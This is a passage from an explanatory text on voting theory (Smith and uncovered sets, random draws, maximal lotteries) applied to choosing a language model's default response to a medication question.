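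The problem is worst when options vary in more than one respect. Cycles can't occur under Duncan Black's single-line condition, but when the options are points on a plane, there is usually no Condorcet winner. Richard McKelvey worked out the consequences in two papers.

Suppose a policy is a pair of numbers, and each of three voters prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal. Voter 1's ideal is (0, 0), voter 2's is (6, 0) and voter 3's is (0, 6). The group starts at (2, 2), between the three ideals, and someone proposes a series of replacements.

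| Policy | Distance from voter 1 | Distance from voter 2 | Distance from voter 3 | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.47 | – |
| (3.9, 3.9) | 5.52 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 2 and 3 |
| (3.9, −3.8) | 5.45 | 4.34 | 10.55 | 1 and 2 |
| (9.7, 2) | 9.90 | 4.21 | 10.49 | 2 and 3 |
| (−9.6, 2) | 9.81 | 15.73 | 10.40 | 1 and 3 |

Each proposal in this series makes two voters slightly better off and the third much worse off. After four votes, the policy is at least twice as far from every voter's ideal as it was at the start. All three would now vote to go back to (2, 2), which completes a cycle. If these five policies were the only options, the Smith set would contain all of them.

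McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when voters judge policies by distance from their own ideal points and there is no Condorcet winner, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any smooth preferences, provided no two voters have identical preferences near any point. Virtually every policy then belongs to a single cycle, including policies that everyone dislikes. McKelvey concluded that the set that majority chains produce is of little use for making a choice, at least in the models economists care about.

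The usual reply is that real agendas don't move policy that far. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller limit the movement using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideals in half. A single vote can move the policy further from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. That is about 3.5 units in the example, and much less when the ideals are nearly balanced around a central point. (Their abstract says that agenda control is easier when the yolk is smaller, but this limit implies the opposite.) They argue that moving towards the centre is much easier than moving away from it, so plausible agendas will end near the middle. This is reassuring about committees that vote a few times, but it doesn't make the Smith set any smaller, because the set includes an option however long the chain of majority votes needed to reach it.

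A similar result holds for discrete options. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) studies votes on how to allot one house to each person. With five or more people, the Smith set can only contain one assignment, two, all but two, all but one, or all of them. Five people and five houses allow 120 assignments, so the set contains either at most two or at least 118.

Answers to a prompt vary in many ways, such as length, tone, caution and detail, so the Smith set of all possible answers may rule out very few of them. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to text, because a sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Voters may also agree so strongly about some qualities, such as whether an answer makes sense at all, that no majority chain leads from a bad answer to a good one. But a larger and more varied pool of answers offers more chances for such a chain. Computing the set for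 a short list of serious candidates is safer than reasoning about everything a model could write.

### Whether any member is good enough

Maura-Rivero and colleagues view the Smith set more favourably. In their example, a model has to summarise the French Revolution. No single summary is likely to beat every other, but a Smith set always exists, and they expect it to consist of high-quality summaries that differ only in nuance. They think any of these would be adequate.

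If every accurate summary beat every inaccurate one, the accurate summaries would form a dominating set, and the Smith set would contain no others. With 20 accurate summaries and 20 inaccurate ones, all 400 comparisons between the two groups would have to favor the accurate summary. If a lively but false summary beats even one dull but true summary in the Smith set, the false one is in the set too. The existence of a Smith set is also no evidence of quality, since the set exists even when it includes every summary.

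A developer can therefore fairly object to a method that picks outside the Smith set, but picking inside it isn't enough to show that the choice is good. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on membership being sufficient, because the maximal lotteries they recommend never give any probability to an option like b.

### The uncovered set

The uncovered set, which Fishburn proposed in 1977 and Nicholas Miller in 1980, is narrower and removes b without requiring unanimity. When there are no ties, one option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers.

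In the three-voter example, the first step is to list what each option beats:

- a beats b and c
- b beats c
- c beats d
- d beats a and b

The next step is to check each win for covering. Option a covers b because a beats both b and c, and c is the only option b beats. No other win is a case of covering. Neither a nor b covers c, because c beats d and they both lose to d. Option c does not cover d, because d beats a and c loses to a. Option d covers neither a nor b, because they both beat c and d loses to c. The uncovered set is therefore {a, c, d}.

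The uncovered set is never empty, because anything that covered an option with the most wins would have even more wins. Every uncovered option can reach every other option in at most two steps. If y beats an uncovered option x, y does not cover x, so x must beat some z that beats y. The Smith set allows chains of any length, so it includes b, which needs three steps to reach a.

An option that everyone ranks below another is always covered, provided each voter has a consistent ranking. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to c must also prefer a to c, so a beats whatever b beats. An option can still be covered if a few voters disagree, whereas the repair that deletes Pareto-dominated options requires unanimity. In the medication example with the questionnaire added, B covers E and A covers D, so the uncovered set is {A, B, C}. This would be true even if twenty voters preferred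 E to B.

A drawback of the uncovered set is that it ignores the size of the majorities. If b beat c by 99 to 1 and a beat c by 51 to 49, a could still cover b. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) includes a more cautious version, the weighted uncovered set, in which one option covers another only if its results against the other options are at least as strong. This version removes fewer options but still removes any that everyone ranks below another.

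When there are ties, covering can be defined in several ways. One version compares what the two options beat, another compares what beats them, and McKelvey's version removes an option only if another covers it in both senses. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) notes that McKelvey's set contains the other two, so it suits anyone who wants to avoid dropping an option on weak evidence. A developer should choose a version before seeing the results.

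Covering excludes outlying policies in McKelvey's model. He proved in 1986 that, when voters judge by distance, the uncovered set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. In the three-voter example, that is about 7 units. The policy the group reached after four votes is more than 11 units from the centre, so it is outside the uncovered set.

Covering can't narrow a three-way cycle, because each option loses to one of the others but beats the third, which beats the option it lost to. A Smith set of four always shrinks to three if there are no ties, since all such sets have the same pattern of wins as {a, b, c, d}. Covering hardly narrows the choice among many evenly matched options. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) reviews results for large tables in which a coin flip decides every comparison. In these tables, the uncovered set and the Smith set both probably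 include every option.

### The bipartisan and Banks sets

The bipartisan set is defined by a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option wins the majority comparison takes a point from the other. If no majority comparisons are tied, there is exactly one best way to randomise, and the bipartisan set consists of the options it uses. Using the majority margins as the stakes would lead to maximal lotteries instead. In the three-voter example, the best strategy is to name a, c and d with equal probability and never b.

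The Banks set uses stricter chains, in which each option beats all the later ones, not just the next. An option belongs to the set if it heads such a chain and no other option beats everything in the chain. For example, d belongs because it heads the chain d, a, b, and the only other option, c, loses to a. The chain b, c doesn't qualify b, because a beats both. The result is again {a, c, d}. Electowiki describes the Banks set as the options that could win a series of pairwise votes under some agenda if the voters were strategic and knew one another's preferences, which fits a legislature better than a pool of annotators.

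Both sets lie inside the uncovered set. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* proves that computing any of these three sets from the Smith set alone gives the same result as computing it from all the options, so it makes sense to find the Smith set first.

Of the two, the bipartisan set narrows more and has the better theoretical support. When a coin flip decides each pairwise majority, it keeps half of the options on average, while the Banks set probably keeps them all if there are many. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) proves that no method can narrow further and remain stable. Stability means that two lists of options each yield the same shortlist if and only if the combined list also yields it. The uncovered set is not stable. Applying it again to its own result sometimes removes more options, so a developer who uses it has to decide how many times to apply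 it.

The sets agree in these small examples, but they do not always. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) shows that the two can have no option in common. Such disagreements need many options, so they matter little for a shortlist of four or five. But they do mean that majority comparisons alone cannot settle what "the best of the Smith set" means. For the medication question, the uncovered, bipartisan and Banks sets all equal the Smith set, {A, B, C}, so the developer still has three behaviours to choose from.

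## Drawing evenly from the Smith set

The majority comparisons leave the medication developer with A (information and advice to see a doctor), B (questions first) and C (information without advice). The simplest way to choose one is a uniform draw, which gives each option in the Smith set the same probability, here one third.

The case for using chance is clearest in the three-voter cycle. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, sets out two basic fairness conditions. Anonymity requires that the outcome not depend on who cast which ballot, and neutrality requires that it not depend on what the options are called. Suppose a rule picks A in this cycle, and we then rename A as B, B as C, and C as A. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB become BCA, CAB and ABC, which are the same three ballots cast by different voters. By anonymity the rule must still pick A, but by neutrality it must now pick B. No fixed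 choice satisfies both conditions, and the only lottery that does gives each option a probability of one third.

Common ways of avoiding a random draw violate one of the two conditions. A tie-breaking list fixed in advance favours some options, and following the chair's ranking favours one voter. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015) set aside all such fixed orders for this reason in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice*.

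The medication ballots lack this symmetry because the three groups differ in size. A fixed rule could use the sizes of the majorities to pick one behaviour and still treat all voters equally and all options equally. The uniform draw follows only if the developer considers just which option wins each comparison. A, B and C are then interchangeable, since each beats D, beats one of the other two and loses to the other. Ignoring the margins makes sense if they are unreliable, for instance because a different panel judged each pair.

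Freeman and colleagues recommend breaking ties by making tiny random changes to the ballots and seeing which option then wins. This works for methods such as Borda's, where almost any small change breaks a tie. It doesn't help with the medication ballots, because the narrowest majority is 20 points and no tiny change reverses it, so the developer has to draw from the Smith set itself.

### Drawing in public

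Whoever runs a draw can cheat, or others can suspect them of it. Walsh and Xia (2012), in *Lot-based Voting Rules*, note that people have called lotteries more egalitarian and less corruptible than elections, but that voters need to trust the randomness. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the list of options and their wording.
2. Collect the comparisons, compute the Smith set, and publish both.
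3. Number the options in the set and announce a formula and a future source of random numbers.
4. When the numbers come out, publish the calculation and allow time for challenges.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, uses a method of this kind every year to pick ten volunteers for its nominating committee. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the procedure. The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names some future public lotteries. After the lotteries, the organiser joins their numbers into one string and applies a hash function, which turns any text into a large, random-looking number that anyone can recompute. Dividing that number by the length of the list and adding one to the remainder gives the position of the first person chosen.

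On 8 July 2026, the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, the last of which took place on 11 July. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives the winning numbers and the whole calculation. The first hash value left a remainder of 20 when divided by 168, the number of volunteers, so the first choice was number 21. The same value leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by three, so the draw would have picked C from a list of A, B and C.

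Eastlake considers stock prices a poor source of randomness because trading halts and mergers make the figures ambiguous. If there are several sources, Eastlake advises that the last should supply much of the randomness, since otherwise anyone with a little influence over it could work out how to steer the result. A choice among three options needs very little randomness, so a single lottery draw of six numbers from 40, which has about 3.8 million possible results, would be enough.

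The list must also be final before any random numbers appear, because adding or removing one entry can change who wins. In *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers*, the committee's chair, Overeinder (2025), warned that a valid late challenge from a missing volunteer would mean choosing new lotteries. After feedback about timing, the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) moved every lottery past the deadline for contesting the list.

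Hoffman (2023) proposed a simpler version in *Simple Random Candidate Selection*, a draft that has since expired. The organiser attaches the same public number to each name, hashes each result, and takes the name with the highest value. If the winner drops out, the next highest takes over and nobody else's position changes.

That is convenient for committee members but wrong for options in a cycle. Suppose the draw picks A and the developer's lawyers then find that A is unlawful. The next option on the list might be C, but without A, B is the Condorcet winner because it beats both C and D. The developer should recompute the Smith set instead of going down the list.

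The method has been used to choose among things as well as people. According to the IETF's *Verifiable Random Selection* (2024), it was used to pick the "xn--" prefix that marks internationalised domain names, and sometimes to set the order of presentations for a wireless networking standard.

### Letting a random voter choose

A uniform draw gives each option an equal chance, however many people like it best, while the random-voter draw gives each voter an equal chance of deciding. The developer deletes every option outside the Smith set, picks one of the 100 voters at random, and adopts that voter's favourite among the remaining options. With D gone, 40 voters rank A first, 35 rank B first and 25 rank C first, so A has a 40% chance of winning, B 35% and C 25%. To run this draw in public, the developer can publish a list of 100 slots, with 40 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C, and use the same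 formula.

The order matters because picking a random voter and adopting their favourite among all four options, without first deleting any, is a different method, called random ballot or random dictatorship.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw from the Smith set | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Random voter, Smith set only | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0% |
| Random voter, all four options | 0% | 35% | 25% | 40% |

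Random ballot is most likely to choose refusal, the one behaviour that loses every comparison, and it never chooses A. Electowiki's *Random ballot* lists it as failing the majority, Condorcet and Smith criteria. Defenders of random ballot can reply that the 40 people who want refusal deserve some chance of getting it. Brandt makes a similar point about votes between two options, where drawing in proportion to support protects a minority from always losing. But he also notes that a proportional draw satisfies fewer people on average. If two of three voters prefer one option, majority rule satisfies two thirds of them, while a proportional draw satisfies an average of five ninths. This drawback is larger than usual in the medication case, because the other 60 voters all rank refusal last.

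If the developer has everyone's ballots, it should use them all to find the Smith set, then draw at random from that set. Walsh and Xia show that a rule can lose Condorcet consistency if a panel of voters is drawn first and only their ballots are used. Suppose four of seven voters prefer X to Y, the other three prefer Y, and a random three of the seven decide by majority. Y's supporters hold at least two seats in 13 of the 35 possible panels, so X loses 37 per cent of the time.

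The random-voter draw requires more information than the uniform draw, because a table of majorities doesn't show how many people like A best among A, B and C. If annotators have judged only some of the pairs, the developer can get this information by asking each of them which of the three they like best.

### Why raising an option never hurts it

Both draws that stay within the Smith set are Condorcet consistent, since a Condorcet winner is the set's only member and so wins with certainty. They are also (weakly) monotonic in Walsh and Xia's sense, which means that moving an option up some voters' rankings, without changing the order of the others, never lowers its probability of winning.

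The proof for the uniform draw has three steps. Let S be the Smith set before the change and x the option that moves up. If x is outside S, its probability is zero and can't fall, so suppose x is in S.

- **The set doesn't gain members.** Only comparisons that involve x have changed, and all of them in x's favour. Every member of S therefore still beats every option outside S, so S is still a dominating set. The new Smith set is the smallest dominating set, so it lies inside S.
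- **x stays in the set.** Suppose the new Smith set left x out. All its members would beat x now, so they would also have beaten x before, when x had less support. They would have beaten all the other outsiders before as well, because those comparisons haven't changed. The new set would then have been a dominating set from the start, and smaller than S, which is impossible.
- **The probability can't fall.** x now shares the draw with the same number of options or fewer.

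The same reasoning applies to the random-voter draw. Any voter whose favourite in S was x still has x as their favourite in S after the change, and therefore in any subset of S that contains x.

### What an even draw overlooks

Under a monotonic rule, an option's probability need not rise in proportion to its support. Suppose the three groups in the medication example had 49, 26 and 25 members instead of 40, 35 and 25. A would beat B by 74 to 26 and lose to C by only 51 to 49, but the uniform draw would still give A a probability of one third. If two people in the group of 26 then swapped A and C in their rankings, A would become the Condorcet winner and its probability would jump to one. If the voters were a sample, a difference of two people could easily be due to chance in who took part. The random-voter draw makes the jump smaller, since A starts at 49 per cent, but it doesn't use the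 margins either.

An even draw also gives an option the same chance as the rest of the Smith set even if it is there only because of a long chain of majorities. In the earlier example with three voters and four options, the even draw selects b a quarter of the time, although all three voters prefer a to b. The random-voter draw never selects b, because b is no voter's favourite.

But such an option can do harm without ever winning. Adding E, the long questionnaire that everyone ranks below B, brings D (refusal) back into the Smith set. The uniform draw then gives D a 20 per cent chance, and the random-voter draw gives it 40 per cent, the same as random ballot.

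Drawing from the uncovered set instead removes both D and E, but an even draw from that set isn't monotonic. Take five options with these majorities:

- v beats w
- w beats y and z
- x beats v and w
- y beats v, x and z
- z beats v and x

The uncovered set is {w, x, y}, because x covers v and y covers z. Suppose x gains enough support to beat y. Then y no longer covers z, because z beats x and y does not. The uncovered set grows to {w, x, y, z}, and x's chance of being drawn falls from a third to a quarter because more people support it. This seems a smaller fault than a one-in-five chance of refusal, since it requires at least five options and a reversed majority. The developer should still choose between the two sets before seeing the ballots.

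### Clones

The most serious practical problem with the uniform draw is that adding near-copies of an option raises its combined chance of being chosen. Suppose someone splits A into three versions, A1, A2 and A3, which differ only in how they phrase the advice to see a doctor. Every voter ranks the three next to each other, where A used to be. Each version beats B and loses to C, just as A did, so all three join the Smith set. The set now has five members, so A's combined probability rises from one third to three fifths, while B and C fall to one fifth each. With k versions of A, the combined probability is k/(k + 2), which is 83 per cent for ten versions and approaches certainty as k grows.

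Whoever wrote the list has decided most of the outcome, even though no voter has changed their mind. This can happen unintentionally, for example when the options are replies sampled from a language model and the model produces twenty near-copies of one reply and a single copy of another.

The uniform draw violates independence of clones. As Freeman and colleagues state this requirement, if an option splits into clones, the clones should share its original probability, and every other option should keep its probability. How a voting rule breaks ties can determine whether it meets the requirement. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, made ranked pairs, a well-known fixed rule, fully resistant to clones by adding a particular way of breaking its ties.

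The random-voter draw meets the requirement. Clones have the same results as the original against every other option, so splitting A doesn't change which of the others are in the Smith set. Voters whose favourite was A now favour one of its clones, and everyone else's favourite is unchanged. The three versions of A therefore share 40 per cent, while B keeps 35 and C keeps 25. If A had been the Condorcet winner, the new Smith set would contain only clones of A, which would share the whole probability.

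Anyone who prefers the uniform draw can merge duplicates before the vote, which restores the one-third chances. This requires someone to judge which options are really the same, and the rankings alone can't settle it. On the original medication ballots, every voter ranks A, B and C next to each other, simply because D is always first or last. By that test the three behaviours would count as clones, although they are the very options in dispute. The random-voter draw needs no such judgement, and it copes better with imperfect copies, because a near-duplicate takes probability from B or C only if some of their supporters like it better. For a list that a model has generated, it is the safer of the two. (Resistance to strategic voting gives no simple reason to prefer either: Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in *Ties Matter*, found no general connection between how hard it is to compute a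 successful manipulation under one draw and under the other.)

### Fair chances and the demand for reasons

The two draws are fair in different senses. Under the uniform draw, each voter's first, second and third choices among A, B and C each have a one-third chance of winning. Under the random-voter draw, each voter has the same 1 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, but their chances of getting their favourite differ. Those who like A best have a 40 per cent chance of getting their favourite and a 25 per cent chance of getting their least favourite. Those who like B best have a 35 per cent chance of their favourite and a 40 per cent chance of their least favourite.

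Both kinds of fairness apply only before the draw. Whichever behaviour the draw picks, at least 60 of the 100 voters prefer the one that beats it. Brandt warns of this kind of majority dissatisfaction, and points out that it doesn't arise when a group can divide the outcome in proportion to the probabilities, as with a budget. A developer that needs one default behaviour can't divide the outcome this way.

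Critics of lotteries object that a draw lets decision-makers avoid giving reasons. Suppose the draw picks C, and a user who stopped taking their medication asks why the model never suggested seeing a doctor. Telling them that the choice depended on the winning numbers in a New Zealand lottery would not give them a good reason for it.

A defender can say that the developer has reasons for what it did before the draw. It excluded refusal because refusal lost every comparison, and it can show that a majority preferred another option to each of the remaining three. Reasons for choosing among those three are hard to trust because people can easily find one for the option they already favour. Someone who favours A can point out that it has the narrowest defeat in the cycle, and someone who favours B can point to its 50-point win over C, the largest in the table. A draw stops the person in charge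 from picking whichever argument suits them.

This reply is convincing for the three-voter cycle, where the ballots give no reason to prefer one option to another. It is weaker for the medication question. If the group agreed beforehand that a narrow defeat counts for less than a wide one, it has a reason to choose A, and a draw would ignore that reason. The reply also fails if the developer isn't prepared to defend every option in the draw. A developer that thinks C is unsafe should remove it before the vote. A then beats both B and D and wins without a draw.

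## Weighting the draw by the size of the majorities

An even draw gives A (information and advice to see a doctor), B (questions first) and C (information without advice) the same chance, although B beats C by 50 points and C beats A by only 20. A maximal lottery takes the sizes of those majorities into account. For the medication ballots, it gives A a 50 per cent chance, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent.

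The probabilities come from a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the payoff is the majority margin between the two. A beats B by 30, so a player who names A wins 30 points from one who names B. In a cycle, a player who always names the same option can be beaten by an opponent who names the option that defeats it. A player who randomises in the proportions given by the maximal lottery can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

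M(x, y) is the margin of x over y, which is negative if y beats x, and p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives to x. The expected margin of p against another lottery q is the sum of p(x) × q(y) × M(x, y) over all pairs of options. The lottery p is maximal if this sum is zero or more for every q. Checking p against each single option is enough, because its expected margin against a lottery is a weighted average of its expected margins against that lottery's options.

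| Rival | From A (50%) | From B (20%) | From C (30%) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 × −30 = −6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0 | 0.3 × −50 = −15 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 × −20 = −10 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 20 |

On average, then, as many voters prefer the drawn behaviour to A as prefer A to it, and the same is true of B and C. Refusal (D) does worse than the lottery by 20 points. The other two draws fail this test. B beats the even draw by an average of 6.7 points, and A beats the random-voter draw by 5.5. (Whether voters would prefer the lottery to a safe compromise is a separate question, which depends on how they feel about risk.)

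### The rule for three options

Suppose A beats B by r points, B beats C by s, and C beats A by t. A maximal lottery must give all three a positive probability. If it never picked C, it couldn't pick B either, because always choosing A would beat it whenever it picked B and tie otherwise. That would leave only A, which loses to C. The same argument shows that it must sometimes pick A and B.

The lottery's expected margin against each of the three must then be exactly zero. Its expected margin against itself is zero, because M(x, y) and M(y, x) cancel out. But this is also a weighted average of its expected margins against A, B and C. None of those can be negative, so none can be positive. This gives three equations:

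- against A: t × p(C) = r × p(B)
- against B: r × p(A) = s × p(C)
- against C: s × p(B) = t × p(A)

In the solution, p(A), p(B) and p(C) are in the ratio s : t : r, so each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the medication example, the ratio is 50 : 20 : 30.

A's chance depends on the contest between B and C because C is the only option that beats A, and B's large win over C makes C risky to name. B has the smallest chance because A, which beats it, loses to C by only 20 points.

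### Counting only who wins

A simpler version of the game gives one point for any win, however large. In every three-option cycle, its lottery then gives each option a one-third chance, the same as the even draw. The options that have a positive chance in this version's lottery form the bipartisan set.

*An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) gives an example in which ignoring the margins looks unreasonable. Of 100 voters, 49 rank Z over X over Y, 48 rank X over Y over Z, and 3 rank Y over Z over X. X beats Y by 94 votes, Y beats Z by 2, and Z beats X by 4. A lottery that counts only wins gives each option a one-third chance, even though 97 voters prefer X to Y. The margin-based lottery gives Z 94 per cent, Y 4 per cent and X 2 per cent. The example is a good argument against equal chances, but using the margins doesn't fully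 solve the problem, because Y is still twice as likely to be chosen as X.

Brandl and colleagues also show that the version that counts only wins can pick a lottery that every voter would exchange for another. In their example, five voters rank nine options, and the majorities are so symmetrical that all nine options get the same probability. Yet every voter would gain if the probability of three of the options moved to three others, because each voter ranks each of the first three directly below one of the second three. They prove that the margin-based version never has this fault. The fault is rare, though, and never occurred in their simulations.

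### Existence, computation and uniqueness

A maximal lottery exists for any set of majorities. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, there is a number v such that the first player can randomise so as to win at least v on average, and the second can randomise so as to lose no more than v on average. Here both players have the same options and face the same payoffs, so either can guarantee whatever the other can. They can't both guarantee a gain, so v must be zero, and a lottery that guarantees at least zero on average is maximal.

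Finding the lottery is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. It looks for the probabilities p(x) that make v as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

- no probability is negative
- the probabilities add up to 1
- for every option y, the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all x is at least v

The answer always has v = 0. A spreadsheet's solver can handle a shortlist, and ordinary optimisation software can handle far longer lists.

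There is usually only one maximal lottery. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997 that this is always so when an odd number of voters submit rankings without ties, and that the lottery then uses an odd number of options. An even number of voters usually produces a single lottery too, as in the medication example. The exceptions involve ties. In the earlier variation where C and A tie at 50 to 50, A still beats B by 30 points and B beats C by 50. A maximal lottery can't pick B, because A beats B and no option beats A. It must also give A at least 62.5 per cent to avoid losing to B. Any lottery that does so and gives the rest to C is maximal.

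In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen (2010) would choose the most balanced of these, the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. It gives A a 62.5 per cent chance and C 37.5 per cent. Choosing A outright is also maximal, and seems better for a group that wants to use chance only where it has to.

### Why the lottery stays inside the Smith set

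Suppose a maximal lottery p sometimes picked an option outside the Smith set. Consider a rival lottery that works in the same way as p but draws again whenever the result is outside the set. Compare the rival with p. When p's own result is inside the set, the two are equally likely to pick each member, so the expected margin is zero. When p's result is outside, the rival's result beats it, because every member of the Smith set beats every outsider. The rival therefore has a positive expected margin against p, so p wasn't maximal. (If p never picks a member of the set, any single member beats it.)

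A Condorcet winner therefore gets probability one and a Condorcet loser gets zero. The lottery can also give zero probability to members of the Smith set. Adding E, the long questionnaire, brings both E and refusal into the medication Smith set, but the maximal lottery stays at 50, 20 and 30 per cent. Its expected margin against E is (0.5 × 30) + (0.2 × 100) − (0.3 × 50) = 20 points, and its expected margin against refusal is still 20 points, so neither gets any probability.

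### An idea with many inventors

Germain Kreweras described these lotteries in 1965. Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984, studied them in more detail and named them. Kreweras counted only wins, while Fishburn allowed any measure that grows with the margin and treats the two options symmetrically. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) lists later rediscoveries by political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists, including Rivest and Shen. Halpern and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers working on dueling bandits call the same lottery a von Neumann winner. Nash averaging, a method of rating players and AI systems, uses a similar game but, according to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), allows any zero-sum payoffs. Nash learning from human feedback uses the game to train language models.

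Rivest and Shen came to the idea while looking for a way to compare two voting methods. They proposed running both on the same ballots and counting how many voters prefer each method's winner. By this measure, no method can beat the maximal lottery on average, whatever the ballots. They also simulated 10,000 elections, each with five candidates and 100 voters, by placing everyone at random points on a sphere and having voters rank the candidates by distance. About 64 per cent had a Condorcet winner.

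| Compared with | Maximal lottery's average lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Plurality rule | 3.00 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 1.39 |
| Borda's rule | 0.25 |
| Minimax | 0.02 |
| Schulze's method | 0.01 |

(Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, and the last two are fixed rules that always choose a Condorcet winner.)

The lead over the last two is negligible because a maximal lottery's expected margin against any option it sometimes picks is exactly zero. The lottery can gain only when the other method picks an option the lottery never uses. In the medication example, a developer who always chose A would tie with the lottery on average. Rivest and Shen argue for chance because every fixed choice in a cycle loses to some other choice, as A does to C. That would matter if somebody were choosing a rival method to beat the developer's, but usually nobody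 is. Being unbeatable in this sense is therefore a fairly weak reason to randomise when a good fixed rule is available.

### What makes maximal lotteries unique

A better argument is that only maximal lotteries satisfy certain requirements together. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl and colleagues prove this for two such requirements.

The first is population-consistency, which means that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins. If a lottery's expected margin against every option is zero or more in both groups, it is also zero or more in the combined group.

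The random-voter draw fails this requirement. Suppose D is removed and a second group of 100 joins the 100 medication voters. In the second group, 40 rank A over C over B, 35 rank B over A over C, and 25 rank C over B over A, which produces a cycle in the opposite direction. In each group separately, the random-voter draw gives A a 40 per cent chance, B 35 and C 25. But in the combined group, A beats B by 105 to 95 and C by 115 to 85, so A is the Condorcet winner and the draw always picks it.

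The second requirement, composition-consistency, is a stricter form of independence of clones. The clones must also divide the original's probability in the proportions the method would give them if they were the only options. Suppose again that the list includes three versions of A. The even draw gives them a combined 60 per cent, but the maximal lottery keeps them at 50 per cent. If a majority prefers the first version to each of the others, the maximal lottery gives that version the full 50 per cent.

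The theorem covers methods that take complete rankings without ties, depend only on the share of voters who submit each ranking, and work for lists of any size. Several technical conditions also apply:

- If there is one voter and two options, the method picks the one the voter prefers.
- Small changes in the ballots can't lead to a lottery far from all those the method previously allowed.
- If the method allows two lotteries, it also allows any mixture of them.
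- Cases where it allows more than one lottery are negligibly rare.

Under these conditions, a method satisfies both requirements if and only if it returns the maximal lotteries. A method must use probabilities to satisfy both. Maximal lotteries are also the only method that satisfies population-consistency, Condorcet consistency and the weaker clone requirement, which doesn't restrict how the clones divide their share.

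The theorem also justifies using the plain margins. Cubing each margin before playing the game would still satisfy composition-consistency, but it would violate population-consistency and change the medication lottery to 78 per cent for A, 5 for B and 17 for C. It is debatable how much population-consistency should matter to a developer, because two groups with real cycles will almost never arrive at exactly the same lottery. The clone requirement has more practical value, especially when a model has generated the list.

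In 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt characterised the same lotteries using two of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives and Pareto efficiency, as summarised in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021). Their result avoids Arrow's impossibility by applying his conditions to preferences over lotteries and by not requiring the group's preferences to be transitive. Preferences must instead be continuous and convex, which ensures that some lottery is at least as good as every other. The method must also treat voters alike.

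The result depends on a strong assumption about the voters. Each must prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the better outcome when both are drawn, so a voter's ranking of the options determines all their preferences between lotteries. Someone who ranks A over B over C must then take the same view of a gamble between A and C whether they find C slightly disappointing or disastrous. People who care about how bad the worst outcome is have reason to reject this assumption, and with it the claim that the result represents them.

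### Near-copies

Real duplicates are seldom exact, but a copy that does no better than the original in any comparison doesn't change the other options' chances, because moving the copy's probability to the original never makes the lottery do worse. Questionnaire E is an example, since it does no better than B against any option.

A copy that does slightly better in some comparisons can change the lottery. Suppose a developer adds A′, which all but two of the 100 voters rank next to A. One of those two moves it below B, and the other moves it above C. Overall, 55 voters prefer A′ to A. A′ therefore beats B by 28 points instead of 30 and loses to C by 18 instead of 20. The new lottery gives A′ 52 per cent, B 19 and C 29, and A's chance falls to zero.

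The effect is much larger when two options are almost tied. Suppose 101 voters compare X and Y, and X wins by 51 to 50. A developer adds Y′, a copy that 100 of the voters rank next to Y. The last voter ranks Y′ over X over Y, so Y′ beats X by 51 to 50. If most voters also prefer Y′ to Y, Y′ wins with certainty, and X's chance of winning falls from one to zero. This can happen even with a million and one voters, so, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a copy can affect the lottery however close it is to the original.

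*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that any rule that follows the majority when there are two options has the same weakness as maximal lotteries, and the example shows why. Y and Y′ are near-copies, so removing either ought to leave the outcome unchanged. But removing Y′ makes X the winner, and removing Y makes Y′ the winner. The random-voter draw from the Smith set also has this weakness, because it follows the majority when there are two options.

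### How extra support can lower an option's chance

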